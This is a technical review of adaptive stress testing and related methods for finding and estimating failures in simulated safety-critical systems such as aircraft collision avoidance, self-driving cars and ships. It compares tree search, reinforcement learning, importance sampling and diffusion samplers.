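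The failures from adaptive stress testing were about 13 times as likely as those from random sampling, if the paper's figure of 13.1 is a ratio of probabilities. The paper defines it as a ratio of log-likelihoods, but these are negative here, so a ratio above 1 would mean that the failures were less likely. The corresponding figure for the cross-entropy method, 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁶¹, makes sense only as a ratio of probabilities.

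An engineer who cares about severity can also keep the original problem and raise the threshold for what counts as a failure. Searching for mismatches above 10 feet, then 100, then 1,000 would give the most likely failure at each threshold. The engineer would not have to decide in advance how much likelihood to trade for an extra foot of mismatch.

### Failures that could really happen

The disturbance model is meant to account for plausibility by giving implausible behaviour a low probability, but in practice models leave things out. Lee and colleagues found collisions in which one aircraft suddenly accelerated towards another as the two were about to pass. They say such manoeuvres are even rarer than their model predicts, partly because the simulator omits the early warnings that tell pilots about nearby traffic.

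A penalty for implausible steps can correct for this. Subtracting 10 from the reward for a manoeuvre has the same effect on the ranking as making that manoeuvre e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times less likely in the disturbance model. The search then solves the original problem for the corrected model. Correcting the model itself is usually clearer, because engineers can compare probabilities with data.

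In their differential experiment, Lee and colleagues added a strong penalty for runs in which a pilot accelerates heavily against an instruction from the system. They did this mainly because the ACAS X team already knew about this kind of failure and wanted to see others, and less because such runs are implausible. A large enough penalty has the same effect as removing those runs from E, while a smaller one would leave the known failure at an arbitrary place in the ranking.

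Another approach limits the disturbances that the search may choose. Sitorus and colleagues report that in an earlier study by Hjelmeland and colleagues, the search set a target ship's accelerations at short, fixed intervals. It found collisions, but the target could steer continuously towards the ship under test or manoeuvre far too aggressively. A later method let the target choose a new waypoint only after it reached the previous one, and every waypoint had to bring it closer to its destination. The paths became more realistic, but the method found only near-collisions until Sitorus and colleagues let the search control several target ships and revised the reward. If a search with such limits finds no failure, the limits may have excluded plausible failures as well as unrealistic ones.

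Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, made plausibility part of the definition of a failure. They tested two driving policies on a simulated two-lane highway, where the search controls one other car. A collision is valid unless that car cuts in or brakes without leaving a safe distance, or accelerates into the tested car from behind. These rules are about the other car's behavior, whereas the blame rules of Corso and colleagues are about the behavior of the car under test.

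Their reward has no likelihood term. At each step, the adversary receives the fraction by which its distance falls short of the safe distance. A valid collision adds 30. An invalid collision subtracts 0.2 for each metre by which the adversary was too close when it began the unsafe manoeuvre.

Under these rules, two cars in the same lane at 25 metres per second have a safe distance of 10 metres. An adversary that stays 6 metres ahead earns 0.4 points per step, or 16 over the maximum of 40 steps, which is less than the 30 points for a valid collision. The penalty for cutting in at 6 metres and causing an invalid collision is only 0.8 points, which the adversary recovers in two steps by staying 6 metres ahead. The main deterrent to an invalid collision is therefore the loss of the 30 points for a valid one.

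Without discounting, the best run under this reward stays inside the safe distance for as long as possible and then ends in a valid collision. The discount factor of 0.95 used in training favours earlier collisions. Neither version ranks valid failures by likelihood. To find the most likely valid failure, an engineer would keep the validity rules as the definition of E and use the log-likelihood of the other car's actions as the step reward.

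With 4,000 evaluations per method, the adversary trained with this reward found more valid failures for both driving policies than an earlier adversary that was rewarded equally for every collision. This is expected, since the count uses the same rules as the reward. A second stage replayed the adversary's successful actions from different starting positions and speeds, and the two stages together found 60% to 70% more valid failures than the adversary alone.

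Humeniuk and colleagues handled repeated failures after the search instead of changing the reward. They described each failure as a sequence of events, such as a cut-in followed by braking, and grouped similar sequences. About 200 distinct failures per driving policy fell into about 12 groups. Grouping failures afterwards can't reveal a type of failure that the search never found.

Rewards are harder to define for systems that take written instructions. In *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025) used tree search to vary the prompts of language models that plan actions. The search found scenarios, sensor configurations and phrasings that made the models act with high uncertainty or crash. A crash fits easily into a failure set, but uncertainty varies by degree, so an engineer has to choose a failure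 threshold or accept a reward that trades likelihood for severity. Likelihood is also harder to define for a prompt than for a sensor. Engineers can measure how often a sensor is wrong by a metre, but they would need records of real prompts to estimate how often a given rewording occurs.

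## Does the search find the optimum that the reward defines?

Even when a reformulated reward keeps the same optimal trajectory, the solver may not find it. It may stop with a much less likely failure or with none at all.

A problem small enough to solve by hand shows how large the shortfall can be. Suppose every run has 50 steps with one disturbance per step, drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A run fails if its disturbances add up to at least 20. If the reward for a disturbance z is −½z², the failure with the highest total reward has a disturbance of 0.4 at every step, and its total reward is −4.

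Random simulation finds failures easily here, with about one run in 430 failing. But the average failing run has a return of about −29, which makes it roughly 100 billion times less likely than the best failure. This is because random disturbances vary from step to step, and the variation makes a run less likely without helping it to fail. Fewer than one random run in 10²⁷ would fail with a return within 1 of the best.

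### How the tree search works

The tree search of Lee and colleagues identifies each state by the seeds that led to it, and each seed fixes all the disturbances in one step. Every iteration is one complete simulation:

1. Begin at the starting state. If the search has tried fewer than k × N^a seeds there, where N is the number of visits and k and a are settings, draw a new seed at random and use it. Otherwise reuse the seed with the highest sum of average return and exploration bonus.
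2. Advance the simulator with that seed. Repeat the choice in the next state for as long as the run stays in states that the tree already contains.
3. On reaching a state outside the tree, add it and finish the run with random seeds. This last part is the rollout.
4. For each seed chosen inside the tree, add up the rewards from that point to the end of the run, and update the seed's average.

The limit in the first step is called progressive widening. *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces* (2017) explains the problem that makes it necessary in *Adaptive stress testing*. An untried choice has an infinite exploration bonus, so a search over a continuous range of choices would never try the same one twice. Billions of seeds have practically the same effect. Without this limit, the tree would stay one step deep, and the search would amount to random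 simulation.

With the settings of Lee and colleagues (k = 0.5 and a = 0.85), a search of 2,000 iterations tries about 320 seeds at the starting state, roughly six times each. A state visited six times has only two seeds of its own. If the search spread its visits evenly, the tree would be three or four steps deep, in runs of up to 50 steps. The tree grows deeper along the branches that the search selects more often, but much of a typical run is still a random rollout. In the problem above, 46 random steps lower the log-likelihood by 23 units on average, whereas the best failure lowers it by 4 in total.

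The averages guide the search, but the seed with the best average may not be on the best trajectory. Suppose ten runs through one seed include a failure with a return of −10 and nine safe runs with returns of −100, for an average of −91. Ten runs through another seed all end in failure with a return of −30. The second seed has the better average, although the best run went through the first.

Lee and colleagues therefore store the best run separately and report it at the end. They expect this run to come from a rollout, and the tree doesn't record rollout seeds, so the search would otherwise lose it. But storing a run doesn't make the search explore near it. In the example, later iterations would mostly use the second seed and return to the first only when its exploration bonus had grown large enough.

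### What the convergence results promise

According to Lee and colleagues, tree search with progressive widening converges to the optimal solution as the number of iterations increases. This is a weak guarantee for the stored run, because random simulation would also find the best run eventually. Whenever the tree search draws a new seed at the starting state, it completes the run with random seeds, so that iteration is an ordinary random simulation. But finding the best run could take an impractical number of iterations, because 32-bit seeds and 50 steps allow about 4 × 10⁴⁸¹ seed sequences.

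Convergence of the averages is a stronger property and harder to prove. Lee and colleagues cite a 2011 paper by Couëtoux and others, *Continuous Upper Confidence Trees*, which discusses convergence and tests the method in experiments. It also gives an example with random transitions in which ordinary progressive widening fails even with unlimited computing power. That example doesn't apply to a simulator in which seeds control all the randomness.

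The original convergence proof for the usual logarithmic exploration bonus was also incomplete. Shah (2019) points this out in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* and proves convergence for a bonus that grows as a power of the number of visits. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) summarises the objection that the original proof relied on independence assumptions that do not hold in practice. Successive returns from one branch depend on each other because the search changes its later choices as it learns.

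*Continuous Upper Confidence Trees with Polynomial Exploration* (Auger, Couëtoux and Teytaud, 2013) proves convergence for infinitely many choices, but the theorem doesn't cover the settings of Lee and colleagues. In the settings it covers, the bonus is also a power of the number of visits, but the widening exponent depends on the depth. For a run of 50 steps, the exponent at the starting state is 1/497, so the search would try a second choice there only after about 4 × 10¹⁴⁹ visits, which makes these settings unusable at this length. The error bound shrinks as n^(−1/500), so halving the bound takes 2⁵⁰⁰ times as many runs, though the true error may shrink much faster.

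*Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) constructs a problem on which convergence is that slow. A run consists of 20 choices between two options, and always choosing the first option earns the best reward, 1. Switching to the second option at the first step earns 0.95, switching at the next step earns 0.90, and so on down to 0 at the last step. The best path therefore looks worse at each step until it is complete.

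With a square-root bonus, a search that tries the second option first in every new state needs more than 10¹⁵⁶⁸³⁷ runs to earn the best reward for the first time. With a logarithmic bonus, it takes even longer. Choosing at random would take about a million runs on average. The random rollouts that Lee and colleagues use would prevent the longest delays, but stress tests can have a similar reward structure, in which each unlikely disturbance lowers the return and the reward gap makes up for it only if the run ends in failure.

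### Failures found in the aircraft study

Lee and colleagues found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, using 2,000 iterations per encounter, and in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters, using 1,000. The two-aircraft encounters came from a statistical model of US radar data. In the three-aircraft encounters, the aircraft started on a circle and headed for its centre, where they would have met after about 40 seconds without intervention. Because the starting positions came from different models, the difference doesn't show that the collision avoidance system performs worse with three aircraft.

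They also compared tree search with random simulation on 100 two-aircraft encounters, giving both methods the same computing time on a laptop. Random simulation found no near mid-air collisions at any of the time limits, while tree search found more as the limit increased. Some encounters where tree search found no collision at a short limit must therefore have contained a reachable one, and it may have missed others even at the longest limit. The advantage over random simulation depends on how rare failures are. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, random sampling found a few failures.

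When a search returns no failure, it may have missed one, or none may be reachable. If n random simulations contain no failure, the failure probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The tree search chose the disturbances in most of its runs, so only the 320 or so that began with a new seed count towards n. They support a bound of about 0.9% for that starting encounter, and near mid-air collisions can easily be rarer than that. To prove that no failure is reachable, an engineer needs an exhaustive method such as probabilistic model checking, which Lee and colleagues say is difficult to apply to large systems.

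### Deep reinforcement learning

Koren and colleagues introduced a deep learning solver in 2018 that draws disturbances from a Gaussian instead of choosing seeds. Its neural network receives the relative position and velocity of each pedestrian and outputs the Gaussian's centre. Training also adjusts the spread. After each batch of runs, the solver raises the probability of disturbances that led to better returns than expected, but limits how far the policy can change in one update. It can therefore fine-tune a disturbance, while a solver that chooses seeds can only replace a seed with another random one.

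The random draws allow the policy to explore, but they also affect the trajectory it produces. In the 50-step problem, a policy whose draws have a standard deviation of 0.2 needs an average push of 0.47 to fail in 99% of runs, and its failures have an average return of about −6.4. Replacing the draws with their average after training improves this to −5.4, still short of the optimum of −4. An engineer who removes the noise should check that the run still fails, because a policy that fails only some of the time may need a favorable draw to fail.

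A policy explores less as it becomes less random. Suppose it has learned to cause collisions in which the pedestrian speeds up, but collisions in which the pedestrian slows down are more likely. If every small change to the policy lowers its returns, training will not move from the first kind of collision to the second. The policy is at a local optimum, and limiting the size of each update does not help it escape.

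### The 2018 comparison

Koren and colleagues ran both solvers on three versions of the crosswalk scene and counted how often each called the simulator's step function.

| | One pedestrian, 2 m from lane centre | One pedestrian, 4 m from lane centre | Two pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return, tree search | −131 | −38 | −161 |
| Return, deep learning | −62 | −1.7 | −52 |
| Calls, tree search (as published) | 491 million | 1.85 million | 1.61 billion |
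| Calls, deep learning | 800,000 | 800,000 | 1 million |
| Deep learning calls as a share of tree search calls | 0.16% | 43% | 0.06% |

In the first and third scenes, deep learning needed less than 1% of the calls that tree search did, but in the second it needed about 43%. The paper's claim that it needed less than 1% is therefore wrong for the second scene.

The published tree search figures are also 100 times the average for a single run, which Koren and colleagues say represents the number of calls needed to have confidence in the results. Compared with a single tree search run, deep learning used 16% as many calls in the first scene, 43 times as many in the second, and 6% as many in the third. The tree search counts stop at the first collision in a rollout, while the deep learning counts continue until it converges to a solution. They don't show how many calls tree search would need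 to match deep learning's returns, or whether it ever would.

The returns are easier to compare, and deep learning had better returns than the tree search in every scene. The tree search's leftover sensor noise accounts for 60 of the 69 points of difference in the first scene and 57 of the 109 in the third.

In the second scene, as in the easy scene of the 2020 study, average behaviour should already lead to a collision, so the best possible return is 0. Deep learning fell 1.7 short of that, and tree search fell 38 short.

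### From a cheap simulator to an accurate one

Both solvers need many simulation steps, which take a long time when the simulator models cameras, lidar and vehicle dynamics in detail. In 2021, Koren and colleagues searched for a failure in a fast simulator first and then used the backward algorithm to adapt that failure to an accurate simulator. The algorithm, which Salimans and Chen developed for video games, trains a policy from points along a known trajectory, starting near the end.

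The solver replays the fast simulator's failure in the accurate simulator and starts training ten steps before its end. Once a run in a batch fails, the starting point moves back four steps. This can turn one hard problem into a series of easier ones, because after a success the policy has learned to cause a failure from the previous starting point. The policy's random draws also let it depart from the original trajectory, which may not fail in the accurate simulator. On harder problems it may have to depart a long way, and what it has learned then helps less.

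Some failures occur only because the low-fidelity simulator is inaccurate. Koren and colleagues limit the training at each starting point and then move to an earlier one, even if no run has failed. After five moves in a row without a failure, they reject the original failure as spurious. Rejecting it usually takes little computation, since runs that start near the end are short.

They tested the method on a crosswalk with four pairs of simulators. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, shows the longest a step in the less accurate simulator can take, as a fraction of a step in the accurate one, for the method to still save computing time.

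| What the cheap simulator simplifies | Cheap steps | Accurate steps, backward algorithm | Accurate steps, direct search | Break-even price of a cheap step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s | 25,600 | 19,760 | 44,800 | 98% |
| State rounded to one decimal place | 57,200 | 13,320 | 46,800 | 59% |
| No filter on sensor readings | 112,000 | 18,600 | 44,800 | 23% |
| No simulated lidar | 100,000 | 6,330 | 135,000 | 129% |

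The backward algorithm used between 4.7% and 44.1% of the accurate steps that a direct search needed, but these percentages leave out the less accurate steps it also ran. In the sensor filter test, the method saves compute only if a less accurate step takes less than about a quarter of the compute of an accurate one.

Koren and colleagues also tried the method on DriveSim, Nvidia's driving simulator, with the same simple driving software. After 265,450 steps in the faster simulator, they found a failure in 4,060 DriveSim steps, which took ten hours. At that speed, 44,800 steps would take about 110 hours.

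Starting from the policy trained in the less accurate simulator, instead of a new one, further reduced the steps needed in the accurate simulator, to 2,840 in the rounding test and 2,750 in the filter test. But in other trials the trained policy found no failure where a new one did. Koren and colleagues suggest that its random draws had become too small for it to explore. They recommend trying the trained policy first and training a new one if it finds no failure.

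These searches often stop short of the optimum. In the rounding test, the backward algorithm reached a return of −729.7 with a new policy and −815.8 with the old one, and direct search reached −819.3. All three searched the same simulator with the same reward, so at least the two with lower returns missed the most likely failure, which is more than 10³⁷ times as likely as the failures they found. In the Go-Explore experiment, the failures that the backward algorithm improved can't have been optimal either.

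Starting in a low-fidelity simulator also biases the search. A high-fidelity simulator may contain a likelier failure that has no counterpart in the low-fidelity one, and training that starts from a different failure may never come near it. Koren and colleagues accept this bias because they want to find a likely and instructive failure, not estimate the total failure probability.

### Repeated training in the ship study

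Sitorus and colleagues compared three deep learning algorithms on their 100 traffic cases and trained each one five times with identical settings.

| Algorithm | Collisions, first training | Mean of five | Range | Average training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximal policy optimisation with memory | 68 | 66.8 | 64–69 | 5.4 days |
| Proximal policy optimisation without memory | 58 | 65.2 | 58–71 | 6.0 days |
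| Soft actor-critic | 54 | 51.8 | 43–57 | 7.1 days |

Proximal policy optimisation limits the size of each policy update. Soft actor-critic adds a reward for keeping the policy random, to encourage exploration. After the first training, memory seemed to lead to ten more collisions, but the version without memory did better in three of the other four trainings. Since two trainings of the same algorithm can differ by 13 or 14 cases, a single training is weak evidence about which cases contain a reachable failure.

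The algorithms also missed different cases. In one, the ship under test was much faster than both target ships, and only soft actor-critic found a collision, by steering a target ship at a wide angle and then turning it sharply. In another, every algorithm except soft actor-critic found one. An engineer can therefore learn more by pooling results from several algorithms than by using only the one with the highest count. Another 4 million decisions of training raised the count for the policy with memory from 68 to 70, so it is still unknown how many of the other 30 cases contain a reachable collision. These counts measure how often a policy causes a collision, not how likely those collisions are.

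### Testing a solver against a known answer

Comparing solvers with each other shows which did better, but they may all be far from the optimum. Testing them on a problem that has been solved exactly would show how far each falls short, and which searches that found no failure missed one that exists.

No published test seems to check whether adaptive stress testing finds a known optimum when the best failure needs unusual disturbances. The crosswalk scenes with a known optimum of 0 are a partial substitute, but any solver that tries an undisturbed run first would solve them immediately. Coquelin and Munos constructed a problem that has an exact answer and is hard for tree search, but it has no disturbance model or simulated system.

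A simplified crosswalk could fill the gap. With 40 pedestrian positions, 10 pedestrian speeds, 100 car positions and 20 car speeds, there are 800,000 states. Let V(s, t) be the highest path log-likelihood of any failure reachable from state s at step t. It is 0 if s is a failure and −∞ if the run has reached its horizon without one. Otherwise, with s′ as the state that disturbance x leads to,

V(s, t) = the maximum over x of [log p(x | s) + V(s′, t + 1)]

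A computer can calculate the value of every state by working backwards from the horizon. With five possible disturbances and 50 steps, this takes about 200 million evaluations, which is a small computation. A value of −∞ at the starting state proves that no failure is reachable from there. The solvers would then search the same simulator without access to these values. If the driving software filters its sensor readings, the state must include the filter's memory, which makes the table of values larger.

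The 50-step problem at the start of this section would complement it, because its disturbances are continuous and its best return is known for any number of steps. For n steps and a required total of b, that return is −b²/(2n). Researchers could lengthen the runs and measure how quickly the gap between each solver's return and the best return grows.

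## What does the most likely failure say about safety?

Even a search that finds the true optimum returns only one trajectory. Koren and colleagues derive an upper bound from it that holds for the likelihood of any other single failure, but not for the overall probability that the system fails.

Suppose a system's most likely failure has a probability of one in a million, and 100,000 other failures have a probability of one in ten million each. The others have a combined probability of 100,000 × 10⁻⁷ = 0.01, so the system fails in about 1% of runs, 10,000 times the probability of its most likely failure. Repairing only that failure would reduce the total failure probability from 1.0001% to 1%.

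Multiplying the bound by the number of possible failures gives a valid bound on the total, but that number is usually too large for the result to be useful. Five possible disturbances per step over 50 steps give about 9 × 10³⁴ trajectories, and engineers rarely know how few of them fail.

If a search stops short of the optimum, at a failure with a probability of 10⁻⁶, the total failure probability is at least 10⁻⁶, because the total includes that failure. But 10⁻⁶ is not an upper bound on the total or on the probability of the most likely failure, because a more likely failure may exist. An imperfect search can therefore show that a system is unsafe, but not that it is safe.

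With continuous disturbances, the search reports a probability density for the most likely failure, which gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the total probability of failure. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) reports both the density and the estimated total for a neural network that detects runways in camera images. The most likely failure found has a likelihood of 0.02, while the estimated probability of any failure is 0.0058. The first figure can be larger because it is a density per degree of approach angle and nautical mile of distance.

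### Typical failures can look different

In the 50-step problem from the previous section, a run fails if its Gaussian disturbances add up to at least 20. The most likely failure has a disturbance of 0.4 at every step. A typical failure looks like ordinary noise with a slight bias toward failure. Its disturbances average about 0.44, but they vary as much as in any other run, and about a third of them are negative.

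The most likely failure is unusual because very few trajectories resemble it. Fifty numbers can scatter around 0.4 in far more ways than they can all lie close to it. Each scattered trajectory has a lower density, but there are so many of them that they account for nearly all the failures. The effect grows with the number of disturbances.

This matters for repairs. If the disturbances are gusts of wind, a repair that works only when all 50 gusts are equal would remove the most likely failure but leave the failure probability almost unchanged. A repair that corrects for the average gust would also prevent the typical failures.

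Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, report figures that show such a gap for a neural network that balances a pendulum against random torques. About 30 of 10,000 ordinary random simulations failed, with an average log-likelihood of −18.4. The most likely of these failures had a log-likelihood of −13.8. A more directed method found a failure at −8.2, about 29,000 times as likely as a failure at the random simulations' average. The pendulum also fell more easily in one direction than in the other, which a single failure could not have shown.

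### The answer depends on the disturbance model

A designer could make ACAS X intervene earlier to prevent collisions caused by sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft, but pilots would then receive more alerts. That could be a bad trade, because Lee and colleagues say these manoeuvres are rarer in reality than in their model.

The search also cannot find failures that the model excludes. In the aircraft study, the sensors had no noise, and pilots obeyed every instruction perfectly after a fixed delay, which was five seconds for the first instruction and three seconds for later ones. The search therefore could not find a collision that depends on a sensor error or a slow pilot, however common such collisions may be.

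Failure probabilities depend just as heavily on the model. Lee and colleagues list near mid-air collision probabilities of 0.017%, 0.036% and 1.9% for one version of ACAS X on three sets of simulated encounters. The software was the same, so the hundredfold difference comes from the encounters.

A small error in the disturbance model can greatly change the probability of failure. The disturbances in the 50-step problem are independent. If a tenth of their variance came from an offset that stays constant during a run, any two disturbances in a run would have a correlation of 0.1, and about one run in eight would fail instead of one in 430. The most likely failure would still be a steady push of 0.4, so in this case the trajectory is more reliable than the probability.

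The crosswalk scene has a similar problem, because its published spreads could be standard deviations or variances. Delecki and colleagues reuse the scene and treat 0.1 as the variance of the position error. With that variance, an error of more than one metre in a given direction has a probability of about one in 1,300. If 0.1 were the standard deviation, the probability would be about one in 10²³.

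### Estimating the total failure probability

The survey by Corso and colleagues describes failure probability as important for acceptance and certification, where a regulator may require it to be below a threshold. The simplest way to estimate it is to draw disturbances from the model, run many simulations and count the failures. This takes too long when failures are rare.

Importance sampling draws failures more often than the model would, and then gives each one a smaller weight. If a trajectory has probability p under the model and the test draws it with probability q, its weight is p/q. In the toy crosswalk, suppose the test draws each of the four trajectories a quarter of the time. C then has a weight of 0.01 / 0.25 = 0.04, D has a weight of 0.0004, and the safe runs count as zero. If 1,000 runs include 250 of each trajectory, the estimate is

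(250 × 0.04 + 250 × 0.0004) / 1,000 = 0.0101

This is the true failure probability, even though half of the test runs failed. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, note that the estimate varies least when q is proportional to p among failures and zero elsewhere. They skew their sampling towards failure modes that a search has already found, which is one way to use the results of adaptive stress testing.

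Centring the sampling on the most likely failure can make estimation much more efficient, but it can also miss other kinds of failure. In the 50-step problem, adding 0.4 to every disturbance makes about half the runs fail. About 320 weighted runs are then enough to estimate the failure probability with a standard error of 10%, compared with about 43,000 runs of direct simulation. Now suppose runs also failed when the disturbances added up to −20 or less. The true probability would double, but the shifted runs would almost certainly never produce the second kind of failure, so the estimate would be half the true value with no sign of a problem.

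Moss and colleagues reduce this risk by exploring as they sample. Their method, Bayesian safety validation, fits a surrogate, which is a cheap statistical model that predicts whether an input will cause a failure and how uncertain that prediction is. Each round tests the real system on three inputs:

- one where the surrogate is uncertain;
- one near the predicted boundary between failures and successes;
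- one drawn from the predicted failures according to their likelihood.

The results update the surrogate. At the end, Moss and colleagues evaluate the surrogate on a grid of 500 × 500 inputs and add up the probability of the predicted failures.

For the runway detector, the two inputs were the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. After 999 runs, the method found 571 failures and estimated the failure probability at 0.58%. Direct simulation would have produced about six failures in the same number of runs. On three artificial problems with known failure probabilities, the estimates were within 1% of the true value after 999 runs.

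Finding many failures doesn't guarantee a good estimate. Moss and colleagues also tried each kind of input alone, with 90 runs on a problem that has two separate failure regions. When they tested only predicted failures, 71% of runs failed, but the estimate was off by 22%. When they tested only uncertain inputs, 4% of runs failed and the estimate was off by 4%. When they used all three kinds together, 30% of runs failed and the estimate was off by just under 4%.

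Moss and colleagues argue that estimating the failure probability also accomplishes the other two tasks, because the method finds failures and can report the most likely one. This works with two inputs, but a crosswalk run with one pedestrian and 100 steps has 600, and a grid with only ten values for each would have 10⁶⁰⁰ points. Random samples of failures would also rarely come close to the most likely one, as in the 50-step problem. Moss and colleagues suggest other sampling methods for larger problems, and they stress that both the failure probability and the likelihood of the most likely failure depend largely on the disturbance model.

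### Sampling the whole range of failures

The failure distribution gives the probability of each trajectory given that the run failed. In the toy crosswalk, trajectory C has a probability of 99% and D has 1%. Corso, Kochenderfer and Lee (2020) chose this distribution as their target because adaptive stress testing "does not necessarily explore the range of possible failures".

Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer sampled this distribution with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the simulator's gradients to move between likely failures. The method needs a differentiable simulator, so it would not work on a sealed binary like the ACAS X prototype. To give safe runs a useful gradient, they subtracted a multiple of the squared miss distance from the log-likelihood. The result has the same form as a reward with a quadratic miss-distance penalty and no constant penalty, and it allows some near misses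 into the sample. Failures made up 98% of the samples for the pendulum, 78% for the crosswalk and 16% for a lunar lander, compared with 0.3% or less for direct simulation on all three.

The new method's pendulum sample covers more kinds of failure than direct simulation did, but probably in the wrong proportions. Failures from direct simulation follow the true distribution, and their average log-likelihood was −18.4, compared with −24.7 for the new method. The averages for the two directions suggest that about two thirds of the new method's failures were in the less likely direction, compared with about a tenth in direct simulation. A likely cause is that each of the new method's ten chains contributed 1,000 samples, no matter how rare the kind of failure it was exploring.

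In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) removed the need for gradients by training a diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators, to turn random noise into sequences of disturbances. They repeatedly trained it on the runs that had come closest to failure so far, until it produced failures. They compared this method with adaptive stress testing, using 100,000 simulations per method on each of the two hardest tasks.

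| | Lunar lander | F-16 ground avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance values per run | 400 | 1,200 |
| True failure probability (estimated) | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Runs that fail, diffusion model | 67% | 69% |
| Runs that fail, adaptive stress testing | 91% | 41% |
| Coverage, diffusion model | 88% | 98% |
| Coverage, adaptive stress testing | 3.1% | 0.2% |

Coverage is the share of 1,000 true failures that have a generated sample nearby. Collecting the true failures for the lander took two billion direct simulations, or 520 days on one processor core.

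We should expect low coverage from a method that looks for one trajectory. Delecki and colleagues don't report how likely the failures it found were, so their comparison doesn't show how well it finds likely failures. On the F-16, its failure rate had a standard deviation of 49 percentage points across five training runs, which suggests that some runs succeeded and others found almost nothing.

Diffusion models can miss failures too. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) applies them to a car crossing an intersection. A single model missed collisions with vehicles from some of the roads because the training data was unbalanced, so the researchers had to train a separate model for each scenario.

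### Covering different failures on a small budget

When each test involves a real robot, even a few hundred runs may be too many. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) try to find many different failures with few tests, using a cheaper system such as a simulator as a guide. They first pick the scenarios that differ most from those already tested, whereas the diversity bonus for adaptive stress testing considers only earlier failures. They then predict each scenario's risk from previous tests, adjust the prediction using the cheaper system's results, and keep the scenarios above a chosen risk. Finally, they group these scenarios and test one from each group.

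Researchers ran 30 tests on a four-legged robot, the first ten of them random. About 60% of the tests exceeded the error threshold for failure, compared with 50% for an earlier method. The most severe errors occurred in 20% of the tests, compared with none for the earlier method. These figures are averages of only two repetitions.

Searching for more varied failures can mean finding fewer of them. In a test of a vision system for cars, the full method found failures in 24% of tests and scored 0.78 for coverage. A version that searched only for high risk found failures in 32% of tests but scored 0.48 for coverage, and one that searched only for novelty scored 0.91 but found failures in 11% of tests. These percentages are not failure probabilities, because the tests were not random draws with known weights.

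### The case for a single likely failure

Adaptive stress testing can find a failure with relatively few simulations, even when failures are extremely rare. In the lunar lander task, direct simulation needs about 1.8 million runs on average to produce one failure. After 100,000 simulations, the policy from adaptive stress testing caused a failure in nine runs out of ten.

A single failure is also easy to replay and examine. Lee and colleagues reported the collisions they found to the ACAS X developers. In one three-aircraft collision, all three aircraft had received conflicting messages about which should climb and which should descend. Normally only one aircraft receives such a conflict, and it stays level while the others go around it. The developers recognised the problem, and the ACAS X and TCAS teams were both working on it. The collision was useful because it exposed a cause that many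 other runs could share. The developers could not have learned what to repair from a failure probability of 0.017%.

*Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, including several of the researchers behind adaptive stress testing, treats finding failures and estimating their probability as separate tasks within sampling-based failure analysis. A JuliaCon talk based on the book, *Algorithms for Validation of Dynamical Systems* (2025), demonstrates both tasks on a pair of aircraft on a collision course. It first uses optimisation to find observation errors that lead to a collision, then uses sampling to estimate how often collisions happen. It also computes every state the aircraft could reach if the errors stay within fixed limits, which can rule out a collision under those limits.
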